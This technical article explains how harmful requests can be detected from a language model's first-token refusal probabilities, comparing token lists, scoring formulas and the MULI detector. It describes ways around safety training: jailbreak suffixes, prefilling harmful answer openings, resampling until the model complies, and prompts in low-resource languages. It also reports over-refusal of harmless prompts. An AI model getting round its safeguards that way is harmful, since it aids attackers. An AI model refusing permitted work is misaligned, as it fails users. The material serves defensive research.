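# Detecting Harmful Requests from a Language Model's Token Probabilities and Boosting Refusal

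## How refusal shows in a model's token probabilities

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to follow instructions and to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as building a bomb or breaking into a house. This training works most of the time but sometimes fails, often because a user has worded the request to get around it. Developers have therefore added filters on what users send and what the model writes, as well as methods that act on the model's computation while it produces an answer.

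Methods of the last kind rely on the probability that a model gives, before each word, to every word that could come next. When a request is harmful, the words that usually open a refusal often get a noticeable share of that probability, even when the model goes on to comply. An operator with access to the probabilities can treat this share as a warning sign and can also raise it to make a refusal more likely.

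### From scores to text

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary, the set of all tokens it can use, runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. To write the next token, the model processes everything so far (the prompt and whatever part of the answer already exists) and computes a raw score, the logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

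$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose three tokens have logits of 5, 3 and 2 and the rest of the vocabulary is negligible. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. At a temperature of 2, they are about 63, 23 and 14 per cent, and at 0.5 the first token has a probability of about 98 per cent. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it, but the order of the tokens stays the same because the ratio between any two probabilities is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. The formula also gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero.

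A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation on the extended text until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

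When a model's output is sampled, whether it refuses depends partly on chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt twenty times per model (five random seeds at each of four temperatures). Depending on the model, the outcome (refusal, partial help or full compliance) varied between runs for 18 to 28 per cent of prompts. Some of this variation is measurement noise. Even at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy, 5 to 12 per cent of prompts changed label, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and inconsistency in the model that judged the answers.

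*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in seven open models, including recent Qwen and Gemma models. When sampled at a temperature of 2, which is high, the models still refused on average 91.9 per cent of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. The loss looks larger when a user can try again. With ten samples per prompt, the models gave at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal to between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the refused prompts, depending on the model.

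### What a refusal looks like

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues a harmful request as readily as any other text. Developers then turn it into an aligned model by training it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding preferred answers over rejected ones (preference training). The safety part of this training raises the logits of refusal tokens such as "Sorry" or "cannot" in response to harmful requests, and lowers those of compliance tokens such as "Sure" or "Here".

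Refusals tend to open with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and a Gemma model of the same size began with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent. The newer Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern. Of the 91 refusals that Howard and colleagues obtained from it with greedy decoding on the harmful prompts of another benchmark, JailbreakBench, 87 opened with "I'm sorry, but I".

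The first-token probabilities show the same thing before the model has written anything. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and examining dialogue agents, reports average first-token probabilities over a set of harmful and harmless requests. The token "I" averaged 0.95 on the harmful requests, while the highest average on the harmless ones was 0.26, for "Here".

A single token is still an imperfect sign of refusal, since "I" opens both "I cannot help with that" and "I would be happy to help". *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the first output token as a stand-in for refusal, and checks this choice by counting how often a model's refusal of a harmful prompt began with the same word as its compliant answer to a reworded version. This was rare for most ways of rewording but very common for a few, and for those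 the first token alone is a poor guide.

Temperature also affects how refusals are worded. In the Qwen2.5 samples that Howard and colleagues analysed, 75.8 per cent of refusals opened with a stock phrase at a temperature of 1, and 51.1 per cent did at a temperature of 2. The rest were softer, such as a reminder that the act is illegal. A short list of refusal phrases would miss many of these.

### Refusal tokens that survive a jailbreak

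A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an aligned model answer a request that it would normally refuse. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examines how such prompts affect token probabilities. Its main example is Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, under a jailbreak that adds a machine-optimised string to the request. At the first position of the answer, "Sure" has by far the highest probability, and the model complies. But "I", "Sorry" and "As" (the start of "As an AI language model") remain among the top candidates. If sampling picked one of them, the answer would probably turn into a refusal. The paper's defence builds on this observation by raising the probability of such tokens.

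They also report that sequences such as "Sorry, I cannot" kept a probability above zero in the models they examined under several kinds of jailbreak. This means little by itself, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The rank of refusal openings is more informative. The jailbreak puts compliance tokens ahead of them, but they stay near the top of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most of which could not sensibly begin an answer.

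The probability that remains on refusal tokens after a jailbroken prompt is evidence of how the model was trained on similar text. Training raised the probability of these tokens after many harmful prompts, and the jailbroken prompt still has enough in common with those prompts for part of that effect to carry over. Xu and colleagues take the remaining probability as a sign of the model's "inherent awareness" of the attack. That is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because the remaining probability does not prove that the model has worked out what the user intends.

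Larsen's data loosely support this reading. A simple classifier that used only surface features of a prompt, such as word count, average word length and the number of sensitive terms, could partly predict which prompts were unstable, meaning that they drew inconsistent answers. Given one stable and one unstable prompt, it picked out the unstable one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Prompts with words such as "bomb" or "hack" drew more consistent answers, while requests for copyrighted text, where the line between harmful and harmless is less clear, were by far the least stable. The correlations with single features are small, and Larsen presents them as exploratory.

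If the weaker reading is right, refusal probabilities should be high on some harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and low on harmful prompts unlike anything in the training data.

### Why the first tokens matter most

The evidence so far comes mostly from the very start of the answer. Qi and colleagues explain why that is the place to look, in what has become the standard account. They compared aligned models with the base models from which developers had trained them, one position at a time, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the divergence at position $k$ is

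$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $\pi$ stands for the probability that each model gives, and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The value is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. It grows when the aligned model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

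To see what safety training had changed, Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions with a harmful answer. They gave the aligned model and its base model each instruction with a growing part of the answer, then compared their next-token predictions. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. A short way into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted the next token much as its base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

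A second experiment shows why such a small change can be enough. Qi and colleagues took the base models, which had received no safety training, and had them continue from the first words of a refusal. GPT-4 rated the finished answers for harm. The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI instructions that led to a harmful answer.

| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
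|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The aligned versions, with no opening supplied, scored 0 and 2.1 per cent. Starting a base model's response with five words of refusal brought it to roughly the same level. This is probably because people rarely write a refusal and then provide what they refused, so a base model has already learned to continue a refusal as a refusal. The experiment shows only that safety training could use this tendency as a shortcut. The divergence measurement is the evidence that it does.

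Researchers have offered different explanations for how training produces this shortcut. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the data, because human writers do not produce examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written otherwise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the logit of the correct token is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If it gives a later word 0.95, the push is 0.05. Training therefore mostly changes the opening and leaves the rest of the refusal nearly unchanged.

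Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. When they measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose steeply after the first positions but settled nearer to one half, which they describe as a soft version of the assumption. The mechanism probably explains a tendency but not the whole effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds another possible cause that is compatible with this one. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters responsible for them receive a learning signal from many positions at once.

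The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model can make a harmful answer very unlikely by suppressing only its first token. This shortcut leaves the rest of the answer largely unaffected, so if the first token appears anyway, little prevents the model from continuing. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, which almost never produced harmful answers under normal conditions, did so in 42.1 per cent of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. The rate rose to 57.0 per cent with forty tokens, so the first five accounted for most of the increase.

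The first position is therefore the natural place to start reading the refusal signal. This results from the training method and can change with it. When Qi and colleagues trained the same model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, the five-token figure fell to 2.8 per cent, and the divergence at later positions rose. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats the concentration on early tokens as established for current models. However, its own model writes an assessment of the conversation before giving a decision, and the divergence from a version without the safety training peaks around that decision. *SAVeR²* (2026), a training method for models that reason at length before answering, reports a divergence that stays high well past the opening on safety prompts and low on general ones.

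### What a detector can track

"Detecting harm" can mean detecting a harmful request, which asks for something no answer should provide; a harmful answer, which provides it; or the model's tendency to refuse. That tendency is a property of the model's probabilities and may not match whether the request or the answer is harmful.

Benchmark results from Howard and colleagues show how poorly refusal can track harmfulness. With greedy decoding, Qwen3.5-9B refused 97 per cent of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench but answered only 69 per cent of the harmless ones, many of which touch on the same subjects. A detector based on this model's tendency to refuse would flag many innocent users. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite weakness on WildJailbreak, which contains many disguised requests, and refused only 73.7 per cent of the harmful prompts. Models also sometimes go off topic in response to a harmful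 request, giving neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

A detector can also respond to whether a request is harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the internal states of diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The median score was 0.9984 for harmful requests that the models complied with and 0.0079 for harmless requests that they refused. A classifier that detected only upcoming refusals would have produced roughly the opposite scores.

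Token probabilities are direct evidence only of the model's tendency to refuse. They indicate a harmful request only to the extent that training has tied refusal to harm. Determining whether refusal and harm are also separate inside the model requires examining its internal activations.

### The basic measures

A detector gives each request a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well this works:

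$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests flagged}}{\text{all harmful requests}} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests flagged}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

Lowering the detection threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so neither means much without the other. Researchers often fix the false positive rate at a tolerable level and report the true positive rate there. *TuCo* (2025), which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a response, reports the share of successful jailbreaks that its score detects while mislabelling at most 5 per cent of all other prompts. Successful jailbreaks are a narrower target than harmful requests, so figures for the two are not interchangeable.

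The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully, according to a judge. Qi and colleagues call this share the harmfulness rate when the prompts are plain requests with no jailbreak. A detector can have a high true positive rate and still barely lower the attack success rate if it flags mainly requests that the model would have refused anyway. The corresponding problem with harmless requests is over-refusal, which means refusing requests that deserved an answer.

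The attack success rate depends on how answers are judged. Xu and colleagues used a keyword test, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase from a list of refusals. This test can both overcount and undercount successful attacks. For Llama-2 with one of the rival defences they compared, it gave an attack success rate of 40 per cent under one jailbreak, but GPT-4 rated the same answers at an average of 1.16 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), so most of the "successes" probably contained little of use to an attacker. Xu and colleagues also found 31 answers out of 250 in which a model first refused and then complied, and a keyword test would count these as refusals. The results also depend on which phrases are on the list. The list in *TuCo* includes "However," and "illegal", which can easily appear in a compliant answer.

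Qi and colleagues scored answers with GPT-4 and counted only those with the highest harm score, and Howard and colleagues took a majority vote among three classifiers. So attack success rates from these papers are not directly comparable, even for the same model and prompts.

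## Choosing the tokens to watch and computing a danger score

A detector has to turn the tens of thousands of logits at the first position of an answer into one score. Its designer chooses which tokens count as signs of refusal, finds the matching vocabulary entries, and picks a formula to combine their logits.

### Which tokens

The simplest approach is to find the tokens that usually open a model's refusals and watch their probability. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did this for five families of open models. For four of them, including Llama-3 and Gemma, the only token used was "I", which begins "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". For Qwen, the paper added "As", from "As an AI". On a small Gemma model, the probability of "I" separated harmful from harmless instructions well enough to replace the much slower method of generating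 an answer and reading it.

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, compared single tokens. They gave Llama-2, an open model from 2023, 100 harmless and 100 toxic prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. They scored each prompt by the logit of one token at the first position. All figures are percentages.

| Token watched | Accuracy at the best threshold | True positives at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
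|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 78.5 | 47 | 31 | 24 |
| "Cannot" | 75.5 | 45 | 13 | 10 |
| "Sorry" | 81.0 | 30 | 9 | 5 |

"Sorry" has the best accuracy, but "I" catches far more toxic prompts when false alarms must be rare. The results in the last column are fragile because they depend on a single harmless prompt, the one with the highest score. With 100 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent allows no false positives.

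Hu and colleagues also tried estimating the probability of refusal by having the model answer each prompt 100 times and counting the refusals. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, this detected none of the toxic prompts. The model apparently refused some harmless prompts all 100 times, and no toxic prompt can score higher. Reading the probability directly avoids this sampling error and takes almost no computation.

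How well the token "I" separates harmful requests from harmless ones depends on the harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues used tasks such as describing two benefits of going to college, and answers to these seldom start with "I". Answers would start with "I" much more often on a service whose users want small talk, role play or personal letters.

Longer lists rely less on any single word. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of where refusal arises inside a model, uses eight refusal tokens, such as "I", "Sorry" and "unable", and eight compliance tokens, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". Temporal Logit Observability, the method in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), uses 26 refusal entries and 21 compliance entries, many of them phrases. It tracks the balance between the two lists through the whole answer, which is probably why the refusal list includes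 words that rarely open a refusal, such as "policy", "guidelines" and "illegal". The compliance list includes "Sure", "Of course", "Step 1" and "Tutorial".

A designer can also derive the list from the model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, did this for two diffusion language models. For each token $v$ they computed how much safety training had raised its probability on harmful prompts:

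$$s(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{\text{aligned}}(v) - p_{\text{base}}(v)\,\right]$$

The average covers the first eight positions of the answer over the first eight steps in which the model fills it in. Wang and colleagues took the tokens with the highest averages as candidates, then dropped those that were also likely on harmless prompts. The same comparison would work at the first position of an ordinary model. However, their harmless prompts were programming tasks, so the filter probably removed few tokens that also begin answers to delicate but innocent questions. Using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would make the filter stricter.

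Any list, hand-written or derived, can fail to measure refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* checks for this by repeating its measurement with 16 random lists of the same size and dividing the result for the real list by the median of the random ones. A ratio near one means the chosen words do no better than chance.

### From words to vocabulary entries

A word on the list can correspond to several vocabulary entries. Most tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) treat "Sorry" with and without a space before it as different tokens. Park and colleagues look up every entry with and without the leading space and delete duplicates. Capitalization also changes the tokens, as does using a straight or curly apostrophe in "can't". Entry numbers differ between models too. "I" is number 40 in Llama-3 and 306 in Llama-2, so a designer has to rebuild the list for each tokenizer.

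Phrases are harder because "I can't assist" spans several tokens. Park and colleagues break each phrase into its tokens and add all of them to the list, regardless of order. This is quick, but it also adds fragments that appear in all sorts of text, such as the digit "1" from "Step 1". For Mistral-7B, the procedure produced 36 refusal tokens and 40 compliance tokens but only 74 distinct tokens, so two must be on both lists. Park and colleagues call the method a deliberate simplification and suggest testing it by removing digits and other single tokens one at a time.

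The more exact alternative keeps the order. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of over-refusal, computes the probability that an answer begins with a given phrase $y$ by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

It then adds up the results for a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate". The sum is a probability only if no phrase on the list begins with another. If the list contained both "I" and "I cannot", the probability of "I cannot" would be counted twice.

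The product also shrinks as the phrase gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token phrase scores 0.125 and a six-token phrase scores about 0.016. To compare phrases of different lengths, a designer can use the average log-probability per token instead.

Scoring a phrase requires the model to process that phrase after the prompt, whereas the model already computes first-token probabilities when it answers. The extra computation may bring only a modest gain. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model unsafe, compares 658 prompts with rewritten versions that drew no detected refusal from the same model. The average log-probability of "I" as the first token was −11.6 on the originals and −1.4 on the rewritten prompts. It was higher on the rewritten version in 96.5 per cent of pairs. The log-probability of the full sentence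 "I can't fulfill that request." was higher on the rewritten version in 99.7 per cent of pairs. Dividing by length did not affect this result because every comparison used the same sentence.

A single phrase also misses refusals with other wording. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces refusals to training examples, uses the probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B and reports that the phrase covers about 88 per cent of the model's refusals.

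The position at which a token's probability is measured also matters. Qwen2.5-7B usually refuses with "I'm sorry, but I cannot". In the examples in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, "sorry" is the third token of this refusal, and "cannot", or another word that completes the refusal, is the seventh. The probability of "Sorry" at the first position is therefore the probability of a different, rarer opening. It can still rise on harmful requests, but it does not measure how likely the model is to produce its usual refusal.

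### Combining the values into a score

The refusal mass is the summed probability of all chosen refusal tokens at one position. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of refusal tokens and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$, then

$$M = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

Arditi and colleagues take the log-odds of this sum, which spread out values close to 0 and 1:

$$L = \ln \frac{M}{1 - M}$$

The log-odds are zero when refusal tokens have half the probability, and negative when they have less. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the same formula for models that take images as well as text.

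The compliance-refusal margin needs a second list, $\mathcal{C}$, of compliance tokens. It is the mean logit of compliance tokens minus the mean logit of refusal tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} z_c \; - \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} z_r$$

A high margin points towards compliance, so a detector flags requests with a low one.

The following example is invented. Suppose that only four tokens have any noticeable probability, and that a model gives them these logits after a harmful and a harmless request:

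| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Sure" | 6 | 6 |
| Logit of "Here" | 5 | 5 |
| Logit of "I" | 4 | 1 |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 2 | −2 |
| Refusal mass | 0.101 | 0.005 |
| Log-odds of refusal mass | −2.19 | −5.26 |
| Compliance-refusal margin | 2.5 | 6.0 |

For the harmful request, the exponentials of the four logits are about 403.4, 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, which add up to 613.8. The two refusal tokens contribute 62.0 of that total, so the refusal mass is about 0.101. With greedy decoding the model opens both answers with "Sure", even though the refusal mass is about twenty times higher after the harmful request.

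Such small values can be informative. Wang and colleagues treat refusal mass as an active signal when it exceeds 0.0059 in one of their models and 0.0022 in the other. They set these thresholds at the 95th percentile of readings on harmless prompts.

Refusal mass depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the masses in the example become 0.24 and 0.06, and their ratio falls from 20 to 4. A detector should therefore compute its score at one fixed temperature, even if the model generates text at a different one.

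When the margin uses a plain average over a long list, the low logits of the many tokens that would make no sense at the current position obscure those of the relevant tokens. Park and colleagues therefore average only the ten highest logits within each list. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* instead uses the log-sum-exp, $\ln \sum_t e^{z_t}$, which automatically gives the largest logits the most weight. The difference between the log-sum-exp values of two lists equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probability masses.

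Park and colleagues tested whether the compliance list helps separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They compared scores by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a random success and a random failure correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the whole answer, the margin had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusal logits alone. The averages of the two lists rise and fall almost together, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared movement. Before the first token, the AUCs were 0.598 and 0.580, so the compliance list added little at that point. Refusal mass doesn't need this subtraction, because softmax already cancels any shift common to all logits.

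### Why the logarithm matters

Hu and colleagues' main detector does without a word list. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight, which it learns from prompts labelled toxic or harmless, and adds up the weighted values:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_{v} w_v \, f_v(x)$$

Here $w_v$ is the weight of token $v$, $b$ is a constant, and $f_v(x)$ is the token's value at the first position. In the standard version, this value is the token's log-odds, rescaled to a common mean and spread. Training penalizes large weights with the lasso, which pushes most weights to zero.

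Hu and colleagues tested how much the scale of the inputs matters by training versions that differed only in $f$ and evaluating them on 362 toxic and 4,721 harmless prompts from ToxicChat. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the versions with log-odds and log-probabilities each caught 42.54 per cent of toxic prompts. The version with raw logits caught 45.03 per cent, and the one with raw probabilities caught 0.28 per cent, which is a single prompt. The raw-probability version's best accuracy was 92.88 per cent, the same as that of a detector that never flags anything.

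The raw probabilities contain the same information, but they work poorly in a weighted sum because most are very close to zero. If "Cannot" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the hundredfold increase may be strong evidence of a harmful request, but it adds only 0.00099 to the token's value. A rise in "Here" from 0.40 to 0.45 adds fifty times as much, though it may have nothing to do with harm. On a logarithmic scale, the first change is 4.6 and the second is 0.12. Log-odds and log-probabilities perform alike because they are almost equal when probabilities are small.

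Using log-odds instead of probability doesn't affect a detector that compares a single refusal mass with a threshold. Both scales put requests in the same order, so every threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. The scale matters when a detector adds weighted values for many tokens or averages values over several positions.

### What learned weights reveal

Hu and colleagues ranked the detector's weights to see which tokens it relied on. A token's rank is the share of all weights that are larger than its own, so a rank near 0 means a large positive weight. Because the training labels are 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, such a token pushes the score towards "toxic". Hu and colleagues write the opposite, that ranks near 0 go with benign prompts, but the formula is the better guide because refusal tokens mostly rank near 0. The table gives ranks in per cent for detectors trained on increasing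 numbers of ToxicChat prompts, and for one trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Token | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | All 5,082 prompts | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.28 | 1.13 | 16.17 | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| "Cannot" | 23.54 | 12.15 | 4.87 | 0.56 | 9.78 |
| "Unable" | 38.72 | 34.42 | 6.41 | 0.10 | 3.70 |
| "Sorry" | 6.75 | 6.72 | 52.65 | 80.43 | 2.41 |
| "Sure" | 93.41 | 74.79 | 70.05 | 25.98 | 90.71 |

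Weights ranked between 15 and 85 are usually very close to zero, so "Sorry" matters to the detectors trained on 10 or 100 prompts but hardly affects those trained on 1,000 or more. It is still informative, since it had the best accuracy of the three tokens tested on their own. A likely explanation is that several refusal tokens rise together, and the lasso keeps only a few from any group that carries the same information. The choice of tokens depends on the data, and "Sorry" ranks high again on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The learned weights are therefore a poor guide for choosing the words on a hand-written list.

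Lists learned from data can also pick up topics instead of refusal. Park and colleagues built alternative lists from the words most typical of harmful answers and of all other answers. The compliance list filled up with words such as "phishing" and "rootkit", and the refusal list with words such as "sleep" and "cooking", because the other answers included replies to harmless prompts. These lists had an AUC of about 0.93 when applied to finished answers from the kind of attack or model they came from, but only about 0.65 on others. A hand-written list captures less, but it needs no labelled prompts and anyone can inspect it.

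### Changing the list, the model or the language

Park and colleagues tried five versions of their list on 60 jailbroken prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. One left out "Sorry", two added entries, and one kept only "Sorry", "illegal", "harmful", "Sure" and "Step 1". The AUC of the average margin stayed between 0.964 and 0.989, though they treat this only as a sanity check because few of the attacks succeeded. The average margin itself varied widely. Before the first token, it was +4.00 with extra compliance entries and −2.61 with the five-entry list. A threshold set for one list therefore can't be used with another, and the sign of the margin has no fixed meaning.

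How well a word indicates refusal or compliance also varies by model. Park and colleagues ranked vocabulary entries by how closely they align with refusal in each model's hidden state, the vector of internal activations from which the model computes its logits. "Sorry" ranked at about the 89th percentile in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but at the 61st in Qwen2.5-7B and the 50th in Gemma-2-9B, which is no better than a random word. "Sure" aligned well with compliance only in Llama. Models that reason before answering also need different lists. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that "Okay" and "Alright" are among the top tokens at the start whether or not such a model later refuses.

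Park and colleagues' list is also limited to English. Translating it may not be enough, because the refusal signal can be weak in other languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of language and model, less than 10 per cent of the English refusal signal remained. The clearest exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 per cent.

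Finally, the choice of score depends on which token probabilities the operator can see. Some commercial services show only the most probable tokens at each position. When Park and colleagues simulated a limit of 20, only 2 to 3 per cent of their refusal tokens were visible on average, and the sign of the margin was correct at only slightly more than half of the positions. Refusal mass is less affected, because any token with a probability above 5 per cent must be among the top 20. However, the limit could still hide a mass of a few thousandths.

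## Screening a request from the first-token probabilities

The earliest useful time to stop a harmful request is after the model has processed the prompt and before the service shows the user any output. By then the model has computed the logits for the first token of its answer, so a detector can turn them into a score and block the request if the score passes a threshold. Researchers have built such detectors on three signals: the model's tendency to refuse, its confidence in its first words, and the grade it gives the request when asked.

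### Counting refusals in sampled answers

The most direct way to measure a model's tendency to refuse a prompt is to sample many answers and count the refusals. Hu and colleagues did this with the 100 answers per prompt mentioned earlier, and also with smaller samples.

The score is the share of answers that start with a phrase from a list of refusals. A service that used this score would have to generate 100 answers for every one it delivered.

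Taking fewer samples hardly changes the accuracy at the best threshold. On the 200 ToxicChat prompts described earlier, accuracy was 78.0 per cent with one sample, 81.0 with ten and 80.5 with 100. Taking 100 samples helps when false alarms have to be rare. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, the score detected half of the toxic prompts with 100 samples and none with one or ten.

At stricter levels even 100 samples fail, because too many prompts tie at the top of the scale. Suppose the model refuses a harmless prompt 99 per cent of the time. The chance that all 100 samples are refusals is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, and the prompt then ties with the most blatantly toxic ones. Reliably distinguishing a refusal rate of 0.99 from one of 0.999 would take thousands of samples. More sampling would also not help with a harmless prompt that the model always refuses.

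First-token logits measure roughly the same thing as the refusal rate, without any sampling. Hu and colleagues split the 200 prompts at the median, once by the sampled refusal rate and once by the logit of "Sorry", and the two splits agreed on 86 per cent of prompts.

### MULI: a detector trained on every token

Hu and colleagues call their trained detector, whose weights the previous section examined, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection). Its score for a prompt $x$, $b + \sum_v w_v f_v(x)$, is a constant plus a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary. To get the value for token $v$, MULI takes the log-odds of the token's first-position probability $p_v$, subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, both estimated on the training prompts and fixed from then on:

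$$f_v(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\ln\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} - \mu\right)$$

For training, a sigmoid function squeezes the score into an estimated probability that the prompt is toxic, $q(x) = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}(x)})$. The training procedure then looks for the weights and the constant that minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \big[-y \ln q(x) - (1-y)\ln(1-q(x))\big] + \lambda \sum_v |w_v|$$

where $y$ is 1 for a toxic prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The first part penalises confident mistakes. A toxic prompt adds 0.11 to the loss if $q$ is 0.9, and 2.30 if $q$ is 0.1. The second part is the lasso penalty, with $\lambda$ set to 0.001. Some restraint of this kind makes sense because the detector has several times as many weights as training prompts. Its measured effect was small, though. Without the penalty, MULI detected 77.90 per cent of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent instead of 81.22,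 but slightly more at 0.1 per cent.

The main experiments, published in 2024, used Llama-2-7B and two sets of real user prompts. ToxicChat supplied 5,082 prompts for training and 5,083 for testing. Hu and colleagues extracted and hand-labelled about 13,500 more from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, and kept similar prompts from appearing in both the training and test sets. They compared MULI with LlamaGuard, a Llama model fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe, and with OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the percentage of toxic prompts detected at each false positive rate.

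| Test set | Detector | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | MULI | 98.34 | 81.22 | 42.54 |
| | Logit of "Cannot" alone | 70.72 | 33.98 | 8.29 |
| | LlamaGuard | 90.88 | 49.72 | 5.25 |
| | OpenAI moderation | 86.19 | 38.95 | 6.08 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MULI | 98.50 | 88.65 | 66.85 |
| | Logit of "Cannot" alone | 82.09 | 43.66 | 2.00 |
| | LlamaGuard | 93.44 | 67.52 | 7.29 |
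| | OpenAI moderation | 98.16 | 81.59 | 63.74 |

MULI also did better than GPT-4o, which Hu and colleagues asked directly whether each prompt was toxic. On ToxicChat, at a false positive rate of 1.4 per cent, MULI detected 86.7 per cent of toxic prompts and GPT-4o detected 71.8 per cent.

The figures in the last column are noisy. ToxicChat's test set has 4,721 harmless prompts, and 0.1 per cent of those is about five, so the few highest-scoring harmless prompts set the threshold. The top three were requests for "naughty lines" to say to a partner, for a sexual tweet and for "something risque". Another labeller might have called some of them toxic, which would have lowered the threshold and raised the detection rate. Hu and colleagues' tables give a sense of the variation, listing the Llama-2-7B detector at 42.54 per cent in one place and 43.92 in another. But noise of this size cannot explain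 MULI's lead over LlamaGuard, since MULI detected 154 of the 362 toxic prompts and LlamaGuard detected 19.

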